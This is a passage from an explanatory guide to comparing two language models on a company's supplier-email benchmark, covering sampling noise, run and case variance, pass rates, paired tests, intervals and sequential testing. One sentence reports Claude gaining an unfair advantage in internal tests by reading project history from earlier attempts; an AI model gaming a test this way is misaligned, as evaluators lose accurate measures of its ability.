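Much of the variation comes from sampling. A model writes one token at a time. For each one, it scores every possible token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A token's probability is proportional to e^(y/T), where y is its score and T is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model starts the delivery date with "14" 80% of the time and "7" 20% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 94% to 6%, and at temperature 0 the software always picks "14".

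The arithmetic on the server also varies. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, whereas 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't control. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and the rest of the reply builds on that token.

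Tools add more variation, because a web search may return different pages or a command may time out. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates on coding tests change with the time of day, probably because servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though it hasn't measured the effect. The manufacturer's model only reads an email, so it doesn't have this problem unless the company also lets it look things up.

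The provider may also change its system without telling anyone. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such changes alter outputs over time, and recommends recording the model version, settings and date, and saving the raw replies. A score from six months ago is therefore a poor baseline, and the manufacturer should rerun its current model whenever it tests a candidate.

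### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the seed, the number that determines the random draws, may not make a model's replies repeatable. Many recent models don't allow a temperature of 0. Anthropic tells users of its latest models to leave the temperature out of their requests, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set it. OpenAI promised only "(mostly) consistent" outputs from fixing the seed in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), which also introduced a "fingerprint", a code that changes when OpenAI updates its servers. Microsoft warns that replies can differ even when the seed and the fingerprint are the same.

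Where temperature 0 is available, it doesn't guarantee identical replies. Thinking Machines asked an open Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". After the researchers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, that change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. Someone who rents a model from a commercial provider can't make the change.

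Differences in wording between runs often do no harm. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. On one set of 250 questions, GPT-4o never wrote exactly the same text in all ten runs, but it chose the same option every time on 95% of the questions. On some sets, though, the gap between a model's best and worst runs reached 15 points. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of a program per experiment at temperature 0, and all of them were correct.

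Small numerical differences matter more when a model writes a lot before it answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a 30-question mathematics competition, the standard deviation of the score was 9 points for a reasoning model but less than 2 for a model of similar size that didn't reason at length. More precise arithmetic removed the variation on this test.

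*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the largest study of this problem, tested coding agents in 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the highest of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points above the lowest, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens and then chose slightly different words. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

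*M-GATE* is more favourable to temperature 0, arguing that it greatly reduces variation and leaves it only on items where two options are almost equally likely. This is plausible for a test with short answers. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct at temperature 0, compared with almost all of them at 0.7.

Less variation between runs doesn't necessarily make a comparison more reliable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce that variation. Suppose a model gets one email right 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. If it always gave its most likely answer, it might always pass the first and always fail the second. The average would still be 50%, but the two emails would be 100 points apart instead of 40. The score would depend more on which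 emails happened to be in the test, and extra runs couldn't reduce that dependence.

A lower temperature can also make the model worse. In one of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. The manufacturer should test each model with the settings it would use for real orders.

### Run noise and case noise

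*Run noise* is the variation in a score that comes from a model answering the same case differently on different runs. *Case noise* is the variation that comes from which of many equally suitable cases the test includes. A different set of 200 emails would give a different gap between the two models even if each model always answered a given email the same way.

To see how the two combine, let a and b be the probabilities that the current model and the candidate pass a particular case. The true gap on that case is b − a. One run of each model gives a measured gap of 1, 0 or −1, which varies around the true gap with variance

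a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)

Averaging K runs of each model divides this variance by K. The true gap also differs from case to case. Call the variance of the true gaps the case variance, and the average of a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) over all cases the run variance. The measured gap on a randomly chosen case then has variance

case variance + run variance / K

The difference between the two models' overall scores is the average of these gaps over N cases. If the cases are independent, averaging divides the variance by N:

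variance of the score difference = (case variance + run variance / K) / N

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

Suppose there are 200 independent cases, the case variance is 0.04 and the run variance is 0.16. These values could describe a fairly hard set of emails on which both models pass about 85% of their runs. With five runs per case, the variance is (0.04 + 0.16/5)/200 = 0.00036, and the standard error is 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

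| Runs of each case | Standard error of the score difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points |
| 2 | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 1.5 points |
| Unlimited | 1.4 points |

The first few extra runs bring most of the benefit, and no number of runs can reduce the standard error below 1.4 points. The manufacturer's own figures would probably be lower if its 200 emails were fully independent, because models that pass 93% and 95% of their runs have a run variance of at most 0.11. But the emails come from only 40 seeds, which raises the standard error.

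New cases reduce the error more than repeated ones do. With the same variances, 1,000 runs per model spread over 1,000 different emails would give a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for five runs of 200 emails. Five runs of 400 emails would give 1.3 points, which is lower than any number of runs of 200 could give. However, a new email takes someone several minutes to write or review, while a run costs about 2 cents. Going from one run to five on 200 emails adds 1,600 runs across the two models, or about $32. It makes sense to run the existing emails about five times before putting further effort into new ones.

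### How large run noise usually is

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025), a researcher at Meta, measured both kinds of noise on many public benchmarks. Wang compared every pair of models case by case, using millions of marked answers. Each model had answered each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 about 1,000 times, which let Wang separate the two kinds of noise accurately.

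In these paired comparisons, run noise was usually larger than case noise. Its standard error was about twice as large on MATH500, and about six times as large on SWE-bench Verified, where Wang compared two versions of a model during training. This is probably because the same questions tend to be hard for models of similar ability, so comparing the models case by case cancels much of the effect of which questions are in the test. Run noise doesn't cancel, because each model's random draws are independent of the other's.

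Wang illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. The table gives the smallest gap between two such models that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

| Comparison | One run per problem | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scores only | 12 points | 8 points |
| Problem by problem | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

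Either improvement alone still leaves a threshold of 8 points. Averaging helps most in a paired comparison, because most of the remaining noise there is run noise.

There are exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise was larger than case noise at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Miller warned about this shift. Wang studied only benchmarks with right and wrong answers, and didn't adjust for related questions. Two models from different developers might also do badly on different supplier emails, which would increase the case noise.

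The manufacturer can estimate both variances from its own results. If a model passes a share s of its five runs on an email, its run variance on that email is about s(1 − s) × 5/4, or 0.20 for four passes out of five. The team adds the figures for the two models and averages over all emails. To get the case variance, it subtracts a fifth of the run variance from the variance of the 200 measured gaps, because five runs leave some run noise in each gap. If the gaps have a variance of 0.072 and the run variance is 0.16, the case variance is 0.072 − 0.032 = 0.04. In a test with five answers per question, Wang found that estimates of the case noise without this subtraction were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

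Variation between runs is often concentrated in certain cases. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) also reports small variation over three full repeats, with standard deviations of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6, and no change in their order. Even when the overall score is stable, a list of the emails with mixed results is useful because some may point to an unclear instruction in the prompt.

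### Fifty games of Zork

In *Same Agent, Different Score*, a programmer describes testing models on Zork, an early text adventure game that keeps its own score. Five models each played five games of up to 100 turns on a home computer. Gemma 4 26B scored 25, 25, 0, 40 and 5, an average of 19, and Mistral Small 24B averaged 12. The scores varied so much that the standard error of this 7-point gap is about 9 points. Each model would need to play about 32 games for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error.

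In the game logs, Gemma took risks, went into the cellar early and died in 80% of its games. Mistral explored cautiously and survived longer, but stopped making progress. The programmer concludes that someone with only one attempt should choose Mistral, whose worst score was 5, and someone who can keep the best of several attempts should choose Gemma. That distinction is useful, but five games are weak evidence for the recommendations, since Gemma's worst score was only 5 points lower.

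The harness also affected the result. The first version let models wander, and Mistral led by 19.5 to 13.0. The second stopped any game in which the model seemed stuck in one place, and both averages fell to 7 or below. The programmer reread the logs and found that this version had cut off two Gemma games in the kitchen, where the model was collecting useful items. More runs with the second version would not have corrected this error. Gemma took the lead only after a third version fixed it.

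### Passing on average, at least once, or every time

Several runs of each case make it possible to calculate three different scores: the average pass rate, the at-least-once rate (pass@k), and the every-time rate, which is the chance that all k runs pass. Many writers call the last one pass^k. For a case that a model passes with probability p, and independent runs, it is

every time = p^k

| Chance of passing one run | At least once in five runs | All five runs |
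|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 95.1% |

A model that passes a case 90% of the time will therefore pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time.

For a whole benchmark, the team has to calculate these rates for each case and then average them. A model with a 90% chance of passing each email has an every-time rate of 59% over five runs. One that always passes 90% of the emails and always fails the rest has the same average but an every-time rate of 90%. Real models fall between these extremes. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks on average, 76.2% at least once in five runs, and 49.1% in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 10% in all five.

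The at-least-once rate is suitable when something can reliably recognise a correct answer, such as a set of tests for a program. Wang describes one model with a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. The second model has a much higher average, but with enough attempts and a reliable checker, the first will solve everything. The at-least-once rate doesn't help the manufacturer, because a real email arrives without a correct record to compare against, so the company couldn't tell which of five answers to keep.

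The average pass rate is the best main measure for the supplier emails. The company processes each email once, so a pass rate of 93% means about 70 failures per 1,000 emails, however they are distributed. Anthropic recommends the every-time rate for agents that deal with customers, who expect reliable behaviour every time.

It also helps to check how strict a reliability rule is before using it. The manufacturer's written rule requires at least four passes in five runs on each of ten essential emails. A candidate with a 90% chance of passing each run would be rejected 57% of the time. With a 95% chance, it would be rejected about 20% of the time, and with a 99% chance, about 1%. More runs of these ten emails would make the decision depend less on luck.

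The company could make its live system more reliable by running each email three times and using the record that at least two runs agree on. If each run independently has a 90% chance of being right, at least two of the three will be right 97.2% of the time. Running each email three times triples the cost and doesn't help with emails that the model usually misreads. The company should test this setup as a separate system, counting the three calls as one run.

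### Carrying out the runs

Each run should begin as a new conversation, with no saved replies from earlier runs. Some harnesses store replies to save money and would return the same answer five times, making it look as if the answers don't vary between runs. Files left from earlier runs can also distort the results. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes gained an unfair advantage in internal tests by reading the project history from previous attempts.

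The team should alternate between the two models and spread the runs over several days and times of day. Otherwise, one model might run on a quiet Sunday and the other on a busy Monday morning. The team should also decide in advance what to do when the server returns an error. If the company's software retries twice, the test should do the same and count the run as a failure only if the third attempt also fails.

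Reporting the best of a model's five scores would overstate its performance, as it does on Chatbot Arena. In the worked example, if each model contributes half of the run variance, its score on a single pass through the 200 emails has a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points. The best of five such scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

Comparing two models by their best scores unfairly favors the more erratic one. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen scored only 0.10 on another attempt.

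Repeated runs also don't count as new cases. Miller warns against pooling all the answers and calculating the standard error as if they were independent. With 20 runs on each of the 200 emails, this mistake would give a standard error of 0.7 points instead of the correct 1.5. The team should average each model's runs on each email, then calculate the standard error from the 200 differences between those averages.

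Advice on how many runs to do can also leave out case noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement typically takes about nine runs of the benchmark per agent. That calculation includes only run noise, so it applies to whether one agent is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks. A company that wants to know how a model will do on next month's emails has to allow for case noise as well.

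## Testing whether the difference between two models is real

Suppose the manufacturer has run each model only once on its 200 emails. The current model passes 160 and the candidate passes 170, a gain of 5 percentage points. Two equally good models could produce a gap like that by luck. The totals alone don't show how likely that is, because it depends on which emails each model passed.

### Counting the emails on which the models differ

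The results might break down like this:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current model passes | 152 | 8 |
| Current model fails | 18 | 22 |

The 152 emails that both models pass and the 22 that both fail give no information about which model is better. That leaves 26 emails, of which the candidate wins 18 and the current model 8. If neither model had an advantage, each of the 26 would be like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test calculates how often 26 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8, in either direction:

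p = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,8)] / 2^26 ≈ 0.08

C(26,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 26 emails. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this test to compare a Yiddish model with Llama 3.1 and runs it with one line of Python. For the manufacturer, the line would be `scipy.stats.binomtest(18, 26, 0.5)`.

The same totals could come from very different numbers of wins and losses. If the candidate had won 10 emails and lost none, p would be 0.002, but if it had won 30 and lost 20, p would be 0.20.

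The exact test is conservative, so Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here it gives a p-value of 0.052, while the usual normal approximation gives 0.0499. Since reasonable versions of the same test can fall on either side of the customary 5% threshold, the team should choose one in advance and not make much of a result this close to the threshold.

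An interval is more useful than a p-value for judging the size of the gain. Let c be the number of emails that only the candidate passes, b the number that only the current model passes, and n the total. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses this formula:

gain = (c − b)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

With b = 18, c = 8 and n = 200, the gain is 5 points and the standard error is 2.5 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, runs from just above 0 to just under 10 points. A small correction by the statisticians Bonett and Price, which adds 1 to both b and c and 2 to n, changes the interval to −0.1 to +10.0 points.

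If the team had only the two totals, it would have to treat the models as if they had been tested on different emails, and the standard error would be 3.8 points, with an interval of −2.4 to +12.4. Pairing helps because models tend to do poorly on the same cases. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models. If two models' scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of cases would.

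### What a p-value of 0.08 means

The p-value means that if neither model had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would turn up in about one comparison in 13. It isn't the probability that the models are equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are. It also doesn't show that the gain is zero, since the interval includes gains of up to 10 points. Even a smaller p-value wouldn't show that the gain matters, because with enough emails a gain of 0.1 points would become statistically significant.

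Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) wrote *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* as a guide to these common misreadings. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that people make fewer mistakes when they see an estimate with its interval, though many still overstate how certain the interval is.

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the candidate is better. The team starts with a "prior", which describes what it believed before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every possible share of wins as equally likely, then after 18 wins in 26 there is a 97% probability that the candidate's true share is above half. This looks much more decisive than the p = 0.08 from the same 26 emails because the p-value counts lopsided splits in both directions, and the prior treats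 a huge advantage as being as plausible as a tiny one.

Hughes prefers to report the probability that the new version is better because people can act on it. In one of his simulations, a new version led by 3 points and had a 72% chance of being better. That figure is easy to explain to a manager, but the team should state the prior with it.

### Error bars on small sets

Most error bars on benchmark scores come from the normal approximation:

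score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / n)

This works well with thousands of cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the approximation for large samples.) If a model passes 20 cases out of 20, the expression under the square root is zero, so the formula implies that the model will never fail. On a real 20-question test of tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found some error bars with no width and others that extended past 100%. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time.

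The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With p as the observed pass rate and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The extra terms pull the interval towards 50%, strongly for small n and hardly at all for large n. The Bayesian alternative treats every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand. After s passes in n cases, the updated belief is a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. The two methods give almost the same answers:

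| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 38 of 40 | 88% to 102% | 83% to 99% | 83% to 98% |
| 186 of 200 | 89% to 97% | 89% to 96% | 89% to 96% |

By 200 cases the choice of method hardly matters for a single score.

Many tools use the bootstrap instead, which draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the score varies. It can't fix the 20-out-of-20 problem, because every new sample also has 20 passes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested many methods on simulated and real results and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 cases.

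Bowyer and colleagues recommend comparing two models on the same cases with a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Arawjo found that the Bonett–Price correction was much faster and more reliable in the worst case than the Bayesian method, which deteriorated above about 125 cases. The correction can also be done in a spreadsheet, so it is a sensible default when each model is run once per case.

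The team needs one interval for the difference between the models, because checking whether two separate error bars overlap can miss a real difference. In the example, the Wilson intervals overlap, at 74% to 85% for the current model and 79% to 89% for the candidate. The same two intervals would result if the candidate had won 10 emails and lost none, which would be strong evidence of a difference.

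### Emails that come from the same seed

So far the calculation has treated the 200 emails as independent, but the five versions of each seed tend to share the same difficulties. If a model fails all five, that is little more than one piece of evidence.

If each seed has m cases, and results on cases from the same seed have correlation r, the variance of the average is larger than for unrelated cases by a factor of

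1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of cases by this factor gives the number of unrelated cases that would be equally informative:

| Correlation r | Factor with five cases per seed | 200 emails are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 143 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 67 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 40 |

When two models are compared, r is the correlation between the differences in their results on each email (the candidate's result minus the current model's). It may be lower than the correlation between one model's results, because a seed that is equally hard for both models doesn't affect the difference.

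The formula also shows why adding more variants soon adds little. With r = 0.3, going from five to ten emails per seed makes the set equivalent to 108 unrelated emails, up from 91. Doubling the number of seeds instead makes it equivalent to 182.

Hughes simulated a shopping assistant with 300 test questions, six on each of 50 catalogue records. Some records contained bad data, which tended to spoil all six answers, so the 300 questions provided only about as much information as 113 independent ones.

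Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP, the reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, so its questions are grouped much like seeds and their variants. The correct standard error there was 1.88 times the naive one.

Miller's formula for the standard error of a paired comparison allows for these groups:

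standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ over seeds of [Σ over the seed's cases of (d − d̄)]²)

Here d is the difference between the models on one case and d̄ is the average difference. The inner sum is large when all the differences within a seed fall on the same side of d̄, and small when those above and below it cancel out. If every seed has the same number of cases, a simpler method gives practically the same answer, which is to average the differences within each seed and treat the seed averages as the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) follows the same principle by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

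### From five runs to a decision

Now suppose the team has made its emails harder than in the earlier examples and run each one five times. The current model passes 800 of its 1,000 runs (80.0%) and the candidate passes 846 (84.6%). McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail per case, so it no longer fits. The team can instead calculate an interval from the seeds:

1. For each email, subtract the current model's pass rate over five runs from the candidate's.
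2. Average the five differences within each seed, which leaves 40 numbers.
3. Calculate their average, 4.6 points, and their standard deviation, here 15 points.
4. Divide 15 by √40 to get the standard error, 2.4 points.
5. Multiply the standard error by 2.02 to get a margin of 4.8 points. The multiplier is slightly larger than 1.96 because the team has estimated the standard deviation from only 40 seeds.

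The 95% interval is therefore −0.2 to +9.4 points. If the differences within a seed have a correlation of 0.3, treating the 200 emails as unrelated would have given +1.4 to +7.8, and the team would have announced a clear improvement that its data don't support.

The team can check the result with a permutation test, which doesn't rely on the normal approximation. If the models are equally good, each seed's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. A program randomly chooses a sign for each of the 40 differences, repeats this for 10,000 rounds, and counts how often the average is at least 4.6 points from zero.

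The team's next step depends on the rule it wrote down before the test. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the rule is to switch if the measured gain in pass rate is at least 2 points, the smallest gain worth having, and the whole 95% interval is above zero. (The same steps work for cost per email.) *Maya a1* (2026), a study of whether the order of the options affects a model's choices, used a similar two-part rule. It set a minimum effect of 5 points and a significance level of 1% before computing the results of its fix.

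The table applies the manufacturer's rule to three possible designs, assuming that each yields the same 4.6-point gain and that run noise accounts for 30% of the variance between the 40 seed averages in the original design.

| Design | Model calls | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seeds, 5 runs | 2,000 | −0.2 to +9.4 | Keep the current model |
| 40 seeds, 20 runs | 8,000 | +0.4 to +8.8 | Switch |
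| 80 seeds, 5 runs | 4,000 | +1.3 to +7.9 | Switch |

Doubling the seeds narrows the interval more than quadrupling the runs does. However, another 40 seeds and their variants might take two days of staff time, while the 6,000 extra calls for more runs cost only $120. Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval to about +0.6 to +8.6.

Keeping the current model after the first result doesn't mean that the candidate is no better. With 40 seeds and five runs, the team would miss a true gain of 4.6 points about half the time. To detect a gain of size δ 80% of the time, it needs roughly

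number of seeds = (2.8 × standard deviation / δ)²

That is about 84 seeds for a gain of 4.6 points. The 2-point gap in the earlier example, between pass rates of 93% and 95%, is much harder to confirm. Seeds probably differ less when both models pass nearly everything, but even if the standard deviation were 10 points, the interval would be −1.2 to +5.2 and the team would need about 196 seeds.

If the candidate has some other advantage, such as a lower price, the company needs evidence only that the candidate isn't much worse. If it can tolerate a loss of up to 1 point, an interval of −0.2 to +9.4 is good enough and it should switch, even though the same interval could justify keeping the current model under a rule that requires evidence of improvement.

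### Adding data until the result turns significant

If a team gets an interval of −0.2 to +9.4, then keeps adding ten seeds and looking again until the lower end rises above zero, it is more likely to find a difference that isn't real. Two equally good models have a 5% chance of producing a significant difference at the first look, and every further look adds another chance of a false positive. In a simulation in *Exploring A/B Testing Mistakes*, five looks raised the false positive rate from 5% to about 15%. Bytepawn's *Early stopping in A/B testing* found that two extra looks roughly doubled it. Stopping this way also exaggerates the gain, because the team stops when the candidate happens to be doing well.

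Website developers know this mistake from comparing versions of a page. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, 2010) warned that people who regularly check a dashboard can see a result marked as significant when it probably isn't.

The manufacturer can still collect more data if its method accounts for checking the results more than once. The simplest option is to write 40 new seeds and base the decision on those alone. Another is to plan two checks, at 40 and 80 seeds, and require a p-value below about 0.029 at either one instead of 0.05, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. In the example, p is about 0.06 after 40 seeds, so the manufacturer continues. If the gain stays at 4.6 points, p is about 0.008 after 80 seeds, and the candidate passes.

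*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to benchmarks, adding cases in batches. It also suggests stopping when the two models are clearly equivalent for practical purposes, or when a worthwhile gain has become unlikely. The method needed 80% fewer cases to estimate single models' scores on a public leaderboard to within 2.5 points. Savings are smaller when comparing models that perform similarly, which may take almost the full benchmark, according to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026).

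Some newer methods let a team check the results after every case, and they work like a series of bets. Suppose the team starts with an imaginary €1 and, before each email on which the models differ, bets 30% of its money that the candidate will win. A win multiplies the money by 1.3 and a loss multiplies it by 0.7. If the models are equally good, the team's money stays at €1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop and declare the candidate better as soon as it has €20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

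After 18 wins and 8 losses it would have 1.3^18 × 0.7^8, or about €6.50, which isn't enough. If the emails kept splitting in the same proportion, it would have €42 after 36 wins and 16 losses. The emails have to be unrelated for this to work, so the team should use only one from each seed.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a more elaborate version for deciding whether an update made a model better or worse by more than a set tolerance, or did neither. An LLM judge helps choose which cases people should mark, and their marks are used to correct the judge's errors. This could suit a job such as writing replies to suppliers, where marking costs far more than running the models.

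### A published example from Meta

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes private coding benchmarks that Meta built from its own code changes for five groups of developers. An AI agent chose the tasks and adjusted each benchmark until it ranked several Claude models in the expected order. The researchers then froze the benchmarks, drew new tasks, and tested two models that had not been used to choose the tasks.

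GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of 552 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a gain of 5.3 points with a 95% interval of +1.6 to +8.9. Judging by the width of the interval, the models had different results on a little over 100 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 passed nearly 70 and GPT-5.4 nearly 40. A one-sided exact McNemar test, which counts only splits in favour of the newer model, gave p = 0.004. Using a one-sided test is legitimate because the researchers had fixed the direction beforehand, but a two-sided test would give about 0.008.

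Some of the 5.3-point gain may come from reliability. The researchers counted runs with no output as failures, and these made up 10% of GPT-5.4's runs and 7% of GPT-5.5's. On the 465 tasks where both models produced a patch, the gain was 3.9 points, with a one-sided p of 0.02. The 5.3-point figure is the better guide for a team that needs working patches. If the team's harness automatically retries after an empty result, the 3.9-point figure may be better, though it leaves out the tasks on which either model produced nothing.

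The grading is a bigger weakness, because GPT-5.5 itself compared the patches with the ones Meta's developers had written and may have favoured its own. In two companion benchmarks, switching to a Claude grader changed the scores but not the ranking, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias in this comparison. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for a biased grader. The result also depends somewhat on one group of developers, without whom the gain falls to 3.4 points and the one-sided p rises to 0.07.

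The paper also gives an example in which 38 paired tasks were too few to tell whether a 10-point drop, which would matter to most teams, was real. The researchers told a coding agent to narrate its work in Early Modern English, and its pass rate fell from 76% to 66%. The interval for the change ran from −24 points to 0, and McNemar's test gave p = 0.22.

### Testing several candidates at once

Suppose the manufacturer tests eight candidates, none of which is better than its current model. With a 5% two-sided test, each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.975^8, or 18%. The real figure is somewhat lower because every candidate is compared with the same current model on the same emails.

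Holm's method corrects for this. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. No adjusted value may be lower than the one before it. With four candidates:

| Candidate | Raw p | Multiplied by | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.012 | 4 | 0.048 |
| B | 0.030 | 3 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.040 | 2 | 0.090 |
| D | 0.300 | 1 | 0.300 |

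Three candidates look significant before the correction, but only one does afterwards. The adjusted value for C would have been 0.080, but it can't be lower than B's.

Correcting for multiple comparisons changed a conclusion in *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), which tested whether models could choose the right kind of doctor from a patient's description. Of 546 descriptions, Gemini was right and Grok wrong on 17, and Grok was right and Gemini wrong on 6. The p-value was 0.035 before correction for four comparisons and 0.104 after, so the difference was no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level.

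Large public benchmarks have the same problem. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't significant. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant, but it needs results for individual questions, which the published scores didn't include. The manufacturer needs a lighter correction, because it only has to compare each candidate with its current model.

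Even with a correction, the winning candidate's measured gain tends to be too high, like the best of several ratings on Chatbot Arena. A better plan is to use the 40 seeds to pick one candidate, then compare it with the current model on new seeds. The second test needs no correction for the other candidates. You can also drop clearly weak candidates early. In an experiment with 395 models, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) identified the top three on MMLU with 6.2% of the full number of runs, because most models were far from the top.

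The team should be just as cautious about separate results for each kind of email. If it looks at 20 kinds, one or two may well show a significant difference by chance. It should check any such difference on new emails before relying on it, unless it named that kind of email in its rule.

### When a switch is cheap and reversible

Requiring a statistically significant difference before switching means keeping the current model whenever the result is doubtful. A team can reasonably object to this if switching takes no money or effort and is easy to reverse. The test guards against switching to a model that is no better, but it doesn't account for the harm of staying with a worse one. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the team should choose the model that is more likely to be better.

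In the worked example, the interval of −0.2 to +9.4 includes zero, so the difference fails the test. But the candidate still has about a 97% probability of being better if the team considered all gains and losses equally plausible beforehand. A more sceptical team, which expected most new releases to raise or lower its pass rate by only about 3 points, would put the probability at 94% and the likely gain at 2.8 points instead of 4.6. This is enough evidence to switch for someone who uses a model to draft replies and reads every draft before sending it.

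The manufacturer's case is less clear, because switching would cost it about €3,000 in staff time. It handles 12,000 emails a year, so a gain of 2.8 points would prevent about 340 failures. In the earlier cost example, the current model's failures cost €7.43 each on average, counting both refusals and wrong records. If the candidate's failures have the same mix, switching would save about €2,500 in the first year, less than the cost of switching. The measured gain of 4.6 points would save about €4,100 and cover that cost. The decision therefore depends on how much the company trusts the measured gain, and two more days spent on new seeds could be worth the money.

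Switching models is also harder to undo if mistakes take time to appear. The manufacturer could go back to its old model in minutes, but it might not discover a wrong delivery date until the bolts failed to arrive. By then, the new model could have processed hundreds of other emails.

A company can use an expected-cost rule instead of a significance rule, which often makes better use of weak evidence. It still has to fix the rule, including the prior and the costs, before it sees any results.

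## Keeping the benchmark private and able to tell models apart

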